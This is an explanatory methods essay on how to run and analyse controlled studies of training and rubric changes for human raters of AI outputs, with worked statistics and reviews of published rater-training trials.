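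A large gap between the arms after the change doesn't show which arm is right. A new rubric may be intended to change the standard. But if a session was supposed to teach the existing rubric, the gap is a warning, and the researcher should compare both arms with the reference labels.

Mixed pairs also make pooled figures misleading. Average agreement across all 190 pairs in the example is about 72%, lower than in either arm. If a developer trains half the raters and tracks only project-wide agreement, that figure could fall because the training worked.

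### Difference-in-differences

Suppose agreement among treated raters rises from 70% to 82%, while agreement among controls rises from 70% to 78%. A before-and-after study of the treated raters would report a gain of 12 points. But the controls gained 8 points without the training, so the estimated effect is

(82 − 70) − (78 − 70) = 4 points

This difference-in-differences calculation uses the controls' change to estimate the counterfactual, in this case that the treated raters would have reached 78% anyway.

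When both arms start at 70%, comparing their final figures gives the same answer as difference-in-differences. But if treated raters rise from 68% to 80% and controls from 72% to 80%, the final figures are equal, while difference-in-differences gives an effect of 4 points. In a randomised study, a gap at the start is due to chance, and part of it would probably have closed by itself. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) write in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that other ways of adjusting for the baseline typically give more precise results in randomised trials.

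The method depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which in their notation is

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | treated] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | control]

Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are agreement in the first and second periods if nobody gets the change, and E means the expected value. The two arms may start at different levels, but without the change they would have to gain the same number of points on average. The researcher can't check this directly, because it depends on how the arm that got the change would have done without it.

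*Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) gives two further conditions. The first is that the change has no effect before it begins. If treated raters read the training slides a week early and their baseline rises from 70% to 73%, the estimate falls from 4 points to 1. The second is that the control raters' results are what they would have been without the change, which would be false if colleagues had passed the training on to them.

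Parallel trends can fail solely because of the scale used to measure agreement. Suppose two existing teams both halve their rate of disagreement through practice. One goes from 80% agreement to 90%, and the other goes from 60% to 80%. If the second team also had a useless training session, the difference-in-differences estimate of the session's effect would be 10 percentage points. If the researcher instead measured the proportional fall in disagreement, the trends would be identical and the estimated effect would be zero.

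Random assignment largely removes this problem. The arms then differ only by chance, so without the change they should follow the same path whether the researcher measures percentage agreement, its logarithm or kappa. Roth and Sant'Anna, whose work Roth and colleagues summarise, showed that parallel trends can hold on every such rescaling only under special conditions, the most prominent being random assignment. Chance differences can still be large when each arm has only a few raters.

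### Testing two changes with a factorial design

Developers often want to introduce training and a new rubric together. A 2×2 factorial design randomly assigns raters to four groups, which get neither change, one of them, or both. Suppose agreement afterwards is as follows:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 70% | 77% |
| Training | 74% | 86% |

Training alone adds 4 points, and the new rubric alone adds 7. If the two worked independently, together they would add 11 and bring agreement to 81%. The group with both reached 86%, so the interaction is 86 − 74 − 77 + 70 = 5 points. Perhaps the training makes more sense to raters when the rubric is clear.

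A before-and-after study of the combined change would measure only the 16-point rise from 70% to 86%, not the separate gains of 4, 7 and 5 points that add up to it.

Because of the interaction, training adds 4 points under the old rubric and 9 under the new one. An analysis "at the margins" compares everyone who had the training with everyone who didn't, which gives the average effect, 6.5 points. An analysis "inside the table" compares individual groups, so each comparison uses only half the participants. *Reporting of factorial trials of complex interventions in community settings*, a systematic review, explains that the marginal analysis uses all the participants but assumes that the two changes act independently.

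*Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* says that many medical trials use the marginal analysis, which compares all patients who received a treatment with all who did not, even when the researchers are interested in the effect of that treatment alone or of adding it to another that already works. A developer who has decided to adopt the new rubric needs to know what training adds to it, which is 9 points. The marginal estimate of 6.5 points would understate that effect.

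Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, recommend choosing between two aims at the start. A study can test two changes with few more participants than it would need to test one, provided the changes don't interact, or it can measure the interaction, which takes many more participants. One study can't normally do both well. Their example of the first aim is a trial of aspirin and a fatty acid for preventing bowel growths, whose designers assumed that neither treatment would alter the other's effect. Kahan and colleagues suggest making interactions less likely by combining treatments that work in different ways or at different times. Training and rubrics both work by changing how raters understand the task, so assuming no interaction would be risky here.

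To measure agreement among trained raters in a factorial study, the researcher should calculate agreement within each of the four groups and then average the results for the two trained groups. With ten raters in each group, the 20 trained raters form 190 pairs, but in 100 of these the two raters use different rubrics. Including those pairs would count differences between the rubrics as disagreement among trained raters.

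The group that gets training but keeps the old rubric needs its own session, because a session on the new rubric would teach these raters the new rules. The trainer should prepare a version that covers the old rubric, with the same format and length.

### Google DeepMind's study of rater assistance

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used several of these precautions with raters of AI outputs. It tested whether an AI fact-checking assistant helped people recruited through the online platform Prolific judge the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot. The test set had 1,918 sentences, with reference labels from the majority vote of three raters in a separate pool trained in fact-checking. Because the study measured the assistant's effect on accuracy, it provides no direct evidence about agreement or training.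 The assistant was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, so the size of its benefit may not apply to current models.

In the first round, 475 people rated the whole set without help. The second round had ten conditions, and each person took part in only one. One group again had no help, and the other nine saw different combinations of the assistant's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and stated confidence, or two opposing arguments. Each group had about 72 people. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. In the third round, the researchers tested a new baseline and three kinds of assistance on all 1,918 sentences.

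| Round | Unassisted accuracy, all 1,918 items | Unassisted accuracy, 280 low-confidence items |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | – |
| Second | – | 67.3% |
| Third | 82.7% | 74.1% |

Unassisted raters improved by about 7 points on each set of items. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice on the study's task and on similar work for other teams. Better raters may also have been more likely to return, which would raise the average even if no one learned anything.

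In the second round, search results with selected quotations raised accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement over the baseline. By the third round, this assistance no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the assistant's verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Without the fresh baseline, that last result would have looked very different. Compared with the second round's 67.3%, an accuracy of 70.0% looks like a gain of 2.7 points. Compared with people who worked without help in the same round, it is a loss of 4.1. (One chart caption gives the second-round baseline as 69.3%, which would still make the harmful assistance look slightly helpful.)

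One of the paper's main results lacks this protection. Between the second and third rounds, the researchers gave search results and quotations to a new group, which all earlier participants could join, but they ran no unassisted group alongside it. They used the majority vote of these raters for the 280 sentences and the AI's own labels for the rest. This combination was right on 91.3% of sentences, compared with 89.3% when they used the unassisted votes from the first round. Jain and colleagues credit the assistance with the improvement but acknowledge that practice may have contributed. The third round provides a fairer test because assisted and unassisted raters were both experienced. In that round, the combination was right on 90.5% of sentences with assisted votes and 90.3% with unassisted votes.

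The design has other weak points. The paper says the pool was split into ten exclusive groups, with earlier participants spread evenly among them, but doesn't say the split was random. It says the studies within the first round, and those within the third, were launched simultaneously, but doesn't say this about the round with ten groups. In the third round, people could join more than one condition, so some unassisted raters may have learned from the assistant, which could have raised the baseline and hidden a benefit.

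### Contamination

Contamination is the spread of a change to raters who were not assigned to it. Ramírez and colleagues measured it in highlighting tasks that had no safeguards against it. Of the 631 workers, 38% were returning workers and 30% crossed from one version to another. Those who moved from a version with highlighting to the version without it were more accurate than newcomers. The researchers then added code that identified each worker's browser, so that a server could assign new workers at random and block those who had already taken part.

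Even when re-entry is blocked, control raters can learn the new rules from other raters in a shared chat channel, from an updated help page, or from a coordinator who answers questions from both arms. Each arm therefore needs its own channel and documents. At the end, the researcher should ask control raters which rules they used and where they learned them.

Contamination can make an effect on agreement look larger, although people usually expect it to make effects look smaller because controls get some of the benefit. In the example about sources, if three of the ten control raters hear about the new rule and adopt it, the arm's 45 pairs fall into three groups. In 21 pairs, both raters still use the old standard and agree 78% of the time. In 3 pairs, both use the new standard and agree 82% of the time. In the other 21, the raters use different standards and agree only 65% of the time. Average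 agreement in the control arm falls from 78% to about 72%, so the apparent benefit of the training rises from 4 points to about 10 because the control raters no longer share a standard.

If the training makes raters more consistent without changing their standard, the split pairs agree about 80% of the time. Control agreement then rises to about 79%, and the apparent benefit shrinks from 4 points to just under 3. A researcher who suspects contamination should look at the labels before guessing the direction of the bias. In the example about sources, the labels would show three control raters suddenly starting to fail responses that cite no sources.

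### Controlling for time and attention

Besides its content, a calibration session gives raters an extra hour on the task, a break from routine, and a sign that someone is paying attention to their work. An active control gives the other arm the same amount of paid time and attention without the part under test. For instance, control raters could practise alone on the same examples that treated raters discuss.

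The choice of control determines which effect a study measures. Suppose agreement is 78% with no session, 80% after solitary practice and 82% after a calibration session. The calibration session raises agreement by 4 points over no session, which is what matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for it. Only 2 of those points come from discussion, and the developer could get the other 2 from solitary practice, which is cheaper. A study with all three arms can estimate both effects, but each arm will have fewer raters than in a two-arm study of the same size.

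In the second round of the DeepMind study, one of the assisted groups served almost as an active control. Raters who saw only search results took the longest per item but were right 68.7% of the time, against 67.3% for the unassisted group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that extra time alone did not produce the gain from selected quotations. The test is imperfect, because reading a long page of search results isn't the same as thinking longer about the answer. Jain and colleagues also offered a separate unassisted group a bonus for accuracy, equal to their hourly pay. Their accuracy was 68.9%, not significantly better than the baseline, so greater motivation probably explains little of the gain either.

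### When randomisation is refused

A vendor may object that training only some raters is unfair, or a client may want everyone on the new rubric. Often they object only to leaving people out permanently, so the researcher can offer the change to everyone, draw lots for who goes first, and use those still waiting as controls. A staggered roll-out does the same across several teams. If places on a course are limited, a lottery among the applicants is arguably the fairest way to allocate them, and it produces a randomised study at no extra cost.

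If the developer chooses who gets the change, a concurrent comparison group is better than none, but the parallel-trends assumption may not hold. Suppose new raters gain 10 points of accuracy in a month through practice and experienced raters gain 2. The trained team is 80% new, and the comparison team is 20% new. If the training has no effect, the trained team will gain 8.4 points and the comparison team 3.6, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the training's effect will be 4.8 points. Comparing new raters with new raters, and experienced with experienced, gives the correct estimate of zero. This requires both teams to include new and experienced raters, and it corrects only for differences that the researcher has recorded.

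Choosing a team because it had a bad week is especially risky, because a comparison team doesn't correct for regression to the mean. In the earlier example, the chosen team's agreement would recover from 60% to 69% by itself. A comparison team at its usual 75% would stay there, so difference-in-differences would attribute all 9 points to a session that had no effect. As before, the remedy is to measure a fresh baseline.

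Researchers often check whether the two groups were already moving apart before the change. Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often miss real differences in trend, and that going ahead only when the test finds no difference can distort the results. They describe a more informative approach, in which researchers assume that the trends diverge after the change by no more than they did before it. For example, suppose the gap between two teams had never moved by more than 2 points from one month to the next, and the difference-in-differences estimate one month after the training is 4 points. The true effect would then lie between 2 and 6 points, before allowing for sampling error. If the gap had sometimes moved by 5 points, the same estimate would be compatible with no effect.

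## Sample size and analysis

Sampling error in these comparisons depends much more on the number of participants than on the number of ratings. If 40 raters each judge 100 items, the study has 4,000 ratings, but one lenient rater affects 100 of them and one confusing item affects 40. An analysis that treats all 4,000 as independent will make the result look far more certain than it is.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated how this affects significance tests. They fitted a model to people's ratings of machine-written summaries and used it to generate ratings of equally good systems. A test at the usual 5% level should find a difference between equal systems 5% of the time. When three people judged all 100 documents, standard tests found a difference in about 40% of trials. With 60 people sharing the work, the rate was still about 3 percentage points too high.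 The summarising systems are now old, but ratings of newer systems have the same structure.

### 190 pairs, 20 people

The problem is worse for agreement, because every rater belongs to many pairs. Twenty raters form 190 pairs, and each rater is in 19 of them, so one careless person lowers agreement in all 19. A simple model of the agreement between raters i and j is

A_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + v_ij

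Here μ is average agreement, a_i is how much rater i raises or lowers agreement with everyone, and v_ij is specific to the pair. For N raters, the variance of average agreement is

4σ_a²/N + 2σ_v²/(N(N − 1))

The first term usually dominates, and it depends on the number of raters. If σ_a and σ_v are both 4 points, the standard error for 20 raters is 1.8 points. Treating the 190 pairs of raters as independent would give only about 0.5 points.

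*Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) reports simulations with errors of this form, in which standard errors that ignored shared members were much too small. The paper's corrected formula was reliable with about 50 to 100 members. Many rater studies have fewer and need the resampling methods described below.

### These raters and items, or future ones

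A developer with a permanent team of raters may only need to know whether training helped that team, but one that keeps hiring also needs to know whether training would help future raters. Answering that second question requires a sample of raters who resemble the future hires. Results from twenty volunteers at one vendor are weak evidence about another vendor's staff, even if the standard error is small.

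The same applies to items. In the earlier example about sources, training raised agreement by about 4 points on a set in which 30% of responses cited no source. If only 10% of everyday responses cite no source, the gain in everyday work would be about 1.4 points.

For accuracy, when two arms of n raters judge the same k items, the standard error (SE) of the difference is approximately given by

SE² = 2σ_r²/n + σ_d²/k + 2σ_e²/(nk)

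- σ_r is the standard deviation of accuracy between raters.
- σ_d is the standard deviation of the training's effect between items.
- σ_e is the noise in a single judgement.

The middle term drops out if the conclusion covers only the items in the study. The first term remains even if the conclusion covers only the raters in the study, because the two arms still contain different people.

### How large a difference a study can detect

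Suppose raters' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, and each rater labels so many items that only the first term matters. The standard error of the difference between two arms of 20 raters is then 8 × √(2/20), or 2.5 points. A study has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (80% power) when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for the power. Two arms of 20 can therefore detect a difference of about 7 points. Halving that to about 3.5 points takes four times as many raters, or two arms of 80.

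More items per rater soon stop helping. If raters are right about 80% of the time, a single judgement has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 points, so luck adds about 40/√k points to the spread of raters' scores on k items. The table shows the difference in points that a study can detect with 80% power if the training has the same effect on every item:

| Items per rater | 20 raters per arm | 80 raters per arm |
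|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 7.1 | 3.5 |

The smallest detectable difference is 5 points with two arms of 80 raters who judge 25 items each (4,000 ratings), but 7.3 points with two arms of 20 raters who judge 400 items each (16,000 ratings). If the effect also varied between items with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the conclusion had to cover future items, the smallest detectable difference for two arms of 20 raters with 100 items would rise from 7.9 to 9.7 points.

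The 8 points are only an illustration, and a researcher can estimate the real figure from the baseline ratings by subtracting the variance due to luck. For example, if accuracy on 50 items has a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance between raters is about 10² − 40²/50 = 68, so the standard deviation is about 8.2. The seven trainee clinicians in the study by Badawi and colleagues were more alike. Before the workshop, their agreement with the experts had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, even with luck included.

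Adjusting for baseline accuracy lets a study detect smaller differences if raters who do well at baseline also tend to do well at the end. If the correlation between baseline and final accuracy is r, the adjustment multiplies the detectable difference by √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.7 would reduce it from 7.1 points to about 5.

A study that compares groups of raters needs many raters, and it can't measure agreement unless at least two people judge the same item. Four works give seemingly contradictory advice about splitting a budget between items and raters, but all of them are about comparing AI systems. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice, and Steen and Markert also favour one judgement per summary. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends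 more workers per item, while *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the best split depends on the metric.

### The cost of assigning whole teams

When a study assigns whole teams to an arm, teammates count for less than the same number of separate raters, because they share a coordinator and pick up each other's habits. The design effect measures this loss:

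1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the share of the variation among raters that comes from differences between teams. For 60 raters in teams of 10 with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 60 raters therefore provide as much information as 60/2.8, or about 21, independent raters.

Larger teams help very little, because with ρ = 0.2 a team of any size provides no more information than 1/ρ = 5 independent raters. Splitting the same 60 people into 12 teams of 5 lowers the design effect to 1.8, which makes them equivalent to about 33 independent raters.

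If the standard deviation is 8 points, then by the usual formula a study with six teams of 10 raters could detect a difference of about 10 points. The realistic figure is nearer 13, because six teams give only a rough estimate of how much teams vary. Randomising raters within each team instead would largely cancel out differences between teams, but it would make contamination more likely.

### A bootstrap that resamples raters and items

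The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Drawing single ratings would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses a version that draws rows and columns separately, which in a rating study are raters and items. The steps are:

1. Within each arm, draw as many raters as the arm contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. If the study assigned teams, draw whole teams.
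2. Draw items with replacement, and use the same draw for both arms.
3. Keep the ratings that the drawn raters gave the drawn items. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains, the copies multiply, so if a rater appears twice and an item three times, that rating counts six times.
4. Compute the statistic in each arm and take the difference.
5. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate confidence interval.

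If the conclusion covers only the items in the study, the researcher skips the second step.

When a rater is drawn twice, the two copies must not count as a pair in calculating agreement, because they always agree. In an arm of ten raters, about a tenth of the drawn pairs are such copies, and counting them would raise 80% agreement to 82%. The researcher can leave these pairs out or replace each with one drawn at random from the real comparisons, a method that *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) describes for comparing images.

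No bootstrap is exact for data with this structure, but some are much less accurate than others. Suppose 20 raters in one arm judge 100 items with 80% average accuracy, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points between raters and 20 points between items. By Owen's formulas, the true standard error of the arm's average accuracy is 2.8 points. A bootstrap that resamples single ratings estimates it at 0.9 points, while one that resamples both raters and items gives 3.1, which is slightly too large. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) shows that, with two factors, the second method's variance estimate is at most about three times the true variance. These results describe long-run averages, so a single bootstrap from a handful of raters can still be very inaccurate.

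### A mixed model for accuracy

A mixed model estimates the effect of training while allowing raters to differ in skill and items to differ in difficulty. If y_ij is 1 when rater j is right about item i, a suitable model is

log[P(y_ij = 1) / P(y_ij = 0)] = β₀ + β₁T_j + u_j + v_i + w_iT_j

T_j is 1 for trained raters and 0 for controls, and β₁ is the effect of training. The random effects u_j, v_i and w_i represent the rater's skill, the item's easiness, and how much more or less training helps on that item than on average. The model treats them as draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero. Leaving out w_i would understate the uncertainty about future items. If the study assigned whole teams to training or control, the model also needs a random effect for each team.

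The effect β₁ is in log-odds, which few readers can interpret, so the researcher should also report the average change in percentage points. For a typical rater and item with 80% accuracy, a β₁ of 0.4 multiplies the odds of being right by 1.49 and raises accuracy to about 86%.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) also used a mixed model to compare fact-checking notes written by AI systems and by people on the social network X. It gave each post its own random effect, because notes on the same post are not independent. The model above suits accuracy, where each judgement has one rater, but the bootstrap and the permutation test are simpler for agreement.

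### A permutation test that follows the assignment

A permutation test measures how often random assignment alone would produce a difference as large as the one in the study. The researcher computes the difference between the arms, then reassigns the arm labels by the original method and computes it again. If coin tosses decided which rater in each matched pair got the training, the researcher repeats those tosses. The p-value is the share of all possible assignments, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large in either direction. For agreement, the researcher regroups the raters each time and recalculates agreement within each new arm, so the overlap between the pairs of raters being compared needs no special correction.

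A randomization test that shuffles single ratings is wrong here. In Steen and Markert's simulations, such a test produced as many false positives as the other standard tests, but it worked once they averaged the ratings into independent blocks.

The number of possible assignments limits how small a p-value a randomization test can produce. Ten matched pairs of raters have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments, which is plenty. Six teams split three and three have only 20, and each has a mirror image with the arms swapped, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The result can't be significant at the 5% level even if every trained team beats every control team. Eight teams split evenly have 70 assignments, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to about 0.03.

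This test checks whether the change affected any judgements by the raters who took part. The bootstrap interval is more useful for estimating how large the effect might be among similar raters in future.

### Where the disagreement lies

A rise in agreement doesn't reveal which kind of disagreement has fallen. Generalizability theory splits the variance of scores into parts. When every rater scores every item once, there are three: real differences between items, differences in severity between raters, and a remainder. With n_r raters and n_i items, the researcher estimates them from the mean squares (MS) of a standard analysis of variance:

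- remainder: σ²_rem = MS_rem
- severity: σ²_sev = (MS_raters − MS_rem)/n_i
- items: σ²_items = (MS_items − MS_rem)/n_r

Two coefficients summarise the result when a developer averages the scores of n raters:

Φ = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_sev/n + σ²_rem/n)

Eρ² = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_rem/n)

These correspond to the absolute-agreement and consistency forms of the intraclass correlation. Here are three imaginary arms:

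| Arm | Items | Severity | Remainder | Φ, one rater | Eρ², one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Training | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| New rubric | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

Training and the new rubric raise Φ equally, but training only makes raters more similar in severity, while the rubric makes them rank the items more similarly. If raters chose between pairs of responses, only the rubric would help, because differences in severity wouldn't affect their choices. If the developer averages raters' scores and wants a Φ of 0.80, either change reduces the number of raters needed per item from six to four.

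The remainder includes raters' inconsistency with themselves, which only repeat ratings can separate out. Estimates can also be negative by chance. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which applies the method to automated essay scoring, sets these to zero, as is usual.

Estimates of how much raters vary in severity are especially poor when there are few raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared two human raters with seven AI raters. Two people provide only one difference in severity, which is little evidence of how much human raters in general vary.

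### Raters who leave

Raters who quit, or whom the developer removes, still count in their assigned arm, as do those who skip a session. For example, training might have no effect, so that both arms of 20 raters would average 75% accuracy if everyone stayed. If the four weakest raters in the trained arm, who average 65%, quit because they find the course tiresome, the other 16 average 77.5%. Excluding the four from the analysis would then make training appear to add 2.5 points.

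Agreement is even more sensitive to raters leaving. When four of 20 leave, the number of rater pairs falls from 190 to 120, a loss of more than a third.

The best remedy is to pay raters to judge the anchor set even after they leave. If some refuse, the researcher can calculate how much their missing scores could change the result. For example, if the four raters who left would have scored between 60% and 80%, the trained arm's true average is between 74% and 78%, and the effect is between −1 and +3 points. A larger difference in dropout between the arms makes this range wider.

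Sometimes the change itself includes removing raters, as when training ends with an exam they must pass. The developer may then reasonably want to compare the labels each process produces, including those from replacement raters. The researcher should describe the difference as the combined effect of training and selection, and should also report the scores of everyone who started.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a result

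The researcher should register a dated plan before the first rating, ideally in a public registry. The plan should name one primary outcome, the statistic and test, the rules for excluding ratings, and the date when data collection ends. Rater studies have many possible outcomes, including agreement, accuracy, confidence calibration and speed. If a change has no effect and a researcher tests five independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

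Secondary outcomes are still worth reporting, with a correction for the number of tests. In Holm's method, the researcher ranks m p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with limits of 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.008, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the first is below its limit of 0.0125 but the second is above its limit of 0.0167, so only the first result is significant, although three of the p-values are below 0.05.

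The plan should also state the smallest difference worth acting on, which depends on how much money and rating time the change uses. A session that takes one hour of a 40-hour week reduces the raters' output by 2.5%. The developer has to decide how many points of accuracy would make up for those lost labels, and the study needs enough raters to detect a difference of that size.

A non-significant result does not show that a change had no effect. Suppose training truly adds 4 points and the standard error is 2.5, as with two arms of 20. The study then has only about a 35% chance of a significant result. To be significant, the estimate must be at least 5 points, which exaggerates the true effect.

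The confidence interval is more informative than whether the result is statistically significant. If the smallest worthwhile gain is 3 points, an estimate of 3 with an interval from −2 to 8 doesn't show whether the training is worthwhile. An estimate of 0.5 with an interval from −1 to 2 is also not significant, but it gives the developer good reason to drop the training because the whole interval is below 3. An interval from 0.5 to 2.5 would be significant, but the gain would still be too small to justify the training.

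### What to report and what papers leave out

A report on a change to the rating process should include:

- the number of raters and teams assigned to each arm, how the researcher assigned them, and how many finished
- the raters' recruitment, expertise, language proficiency, pay and previous training
- the number of items, the number of ratings per rater, and how many raters judged each item
- the full rubric and training materials for every arm
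- the registered plan, the smallest difference worth acting on, and any departures from the plan
- results for every outcome, with confidence intervals and a note of whether they allow for new raters, new items or both
- exclusions in each arm, and the result with and without them
- the spread of accuracy between raters and the correlation within teams, which other researchers need to plan their own studies
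- individual ratings with anonymous rater and item numbers, where privacy allows

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how 1,603 papers from major language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025 reported 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers gave the source of annotators for 90.4% of tasks, their expertise for 86.5%, and the number of items for 86.0%. They made usable guidelines available for only 34.1% of tasks and mentioned training the annotators for only 18.7%. Annotators may have been trained for some of the other tasks too, so readers can't compare trained and untrained groups across papers.

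Reporting improved in some respects between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025. The share of tasks with a stated total number of annotators rose from 49.5% to 68.4%, and the share that mentioned training rose from 12.9% to 21.0%. But the share that stated the number of annotators per item, which any analysis of agreement requires, fell from 68.9% to 63.2%. By the survey's counts, 58% of tasks in the later period had no reported agreement statistic, though some of these had a single annotator or involved writing text, so such a statistic may not apply to them.

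Papers that used people to evaluate AI outputs gave less detail than papers that built datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also tested whether a reporting checklist that the field introduced in 2022 had an effect. They found no substantial immediate improvement, and scores rose more slowly afterwards, but they had only eight yearly averages, which is few for an interrupted time series.

The AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted these data. In a test set, it matched the researchers' agreed labels on 79.9% of fields, so individual percentages could be somewhat off. Two human annotators matched each other about as often (79.2%). The survey selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation, so reporting may look better in this sample than it is elsewhere.

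Older surveys found similar gaps. Steen and Markert found that only 26 of 95 human evaluations of summarising systems from 2017 to 2019 fully described how items were divided among annotators. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether 300 ratings came from three people or 300. Klie and colleagues found that samples were often too small for sound conclusions about agreement or error rates.

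## Testing rater training and calibration sessions

Few researchers have compared trained raters with untrained ones working at the same time, and most of those who have were studying medicine or crowdsourcing. A limited search of preprints found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned raters of AI outputs to training or no training, though developers may have run such trials privately. For now, anyone deciding whether to pay for a calibration session has to rely mainly on evidence about raters of things other than AI outputs.

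### Kinds of training and what each could change

In their review of 14 studies of physicians, Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, use an older classification by Woehr and Huffcutt that divides rater training into four types. Applied to raters who score chatbot answers, they would look like this:

- **Performance dimension training** is instruction in the rubric. Raters learn what "helpfulness" covers before they score anything. This could remove disagreement that comes from reading the same word differently, but not disagreement about cases the rubric leaves open.
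- **Frame-of-reference training** teaches a shared standard from scored examples. Raters see an answer that deserves a 2 and one that deserves a 4, learn why, and often practise on more examples with feedback. This could bring raters' severity into line and make them rank answers more alike.
- **Behavioural observation training** teaches raters to record details before forming an overall view, for instance by listing an answer's factual errors before scoring it. This could make each rater more consistent and more accurate.
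- **Rater error training** warns raters about common faults. These include leniency, bunching scores in the middle of the scale, and the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the score for every quality.

Warning raters about one kind of error can lead them to make another. If 90% of responses deserve a pass and a warning against leniency leads a rater to pass only 80%, at least 10% of that rater's verdicts are wrong.

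Group discussion and practice with feedback can each be part of any of these types of training or be used alone. The value of practice depends on the quality of the feedback, because raters will repeat any mistakes the trainer teaches them. Discussion can reveal gaps in the rubric, but the group may also just adopt the view of its most confident member.

According to Vergis and colleagues, Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis of 29 performance appraisal studies found that all four types of rater training had moderate benefits and that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy most. The later medical trials are less encouraging.

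### Four raters and 56 studies

The largest effect comes from one of the smallest trials, *Effect of standardized training* (da Costa, Beckett and colleagues, 2017). It tested training in a tool from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Raters using the tool read a report of a clinical trial and judge whether features of its design, such as how it concealed the treatment from patients, create a low, unclear or high risk of bias. This resembles rating an AI output against a checklist.

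The raters were four doctoral students with no experience of the tool. A computer assigned two to each arm, and nobody told them which arm they were in. All four attended the same one-hour lecture, and the control pair also received optional reading. The trained pair received detailed written instructions, discussed them with a trainer, and practised on ten articles, with feedback after the fifth and the tenth. Their training took about eight hours in all. Both pairs then rated 56 studies not used in the training. Two experienced raters provided the reference labels.

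| Weighted kappa across six kinds of bias | Trained pair | Control pair |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the pair | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.38 |
| Agreement with the reference, after each pair settled its differences | 0.41 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.81 |

The trained pair agreed almost perfectly with each other but much less with the reference. When they judged whether the people measuring a trial's outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received, their kappa was 1.00 with each other and 0.41 with the reference. They matched the reference better than the control pair did on all six kinds of bias, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

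Even this comparison favours the trained pair. The experienced raters used the same written instructions as the training, and one of them was the trainer, so the trained students had learned the conventions behind the reference labels. The trained pair also had seven more hours of preparation and a more detailed rubric. Because the trial tested several changes at once, a developer can't tell whether handing out the instructions alone would have worked as well.

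With two raters per arm, each arm has only one pair. The 56 studies are enough to show that these two trained students agreed more than these two controls. They are weak evidence about other students, because one control rater who misunderstood the tool would have lowered that pair's agreement on every kind of bias. There are only six ways to choose two of four people for training, so a permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/6, or 0.33. da Costa and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for agreement within pairs, but these almost certainly reflect variation among the studies, not among people.

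The trained pair's near-perfect agreement is still unlikely to be luck, since earlier research had generally found low agreement with this tool. The trial is good evidence that two novices can reach such agreement within a day. It can't show how often training would achieve this or how large the average benefit would be.

### Trials with surgeons and other physicians

Ten of the 14 studies that Vergis and colleagues reviewed were randomised. Four of the 14 had surgeons assess technical skill, and none of those four found a significant benefit from training. Two of the four reported on the same 47 surgeons. Some of the surgeons watched a frame-of-reference video and the rest had no training, then all of them rated videos of trainees suturing and tying knots. Agreement tended to be higher in the trained group, but the difference was not significant.

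Another trial gave eight surgeons either a video about rating errors or no training. Their consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.71 in the trained group and 0.80 in the untrained group. The trial was very unlikely to detect a benefit because it had so few surgeons and consistency was already high without training.

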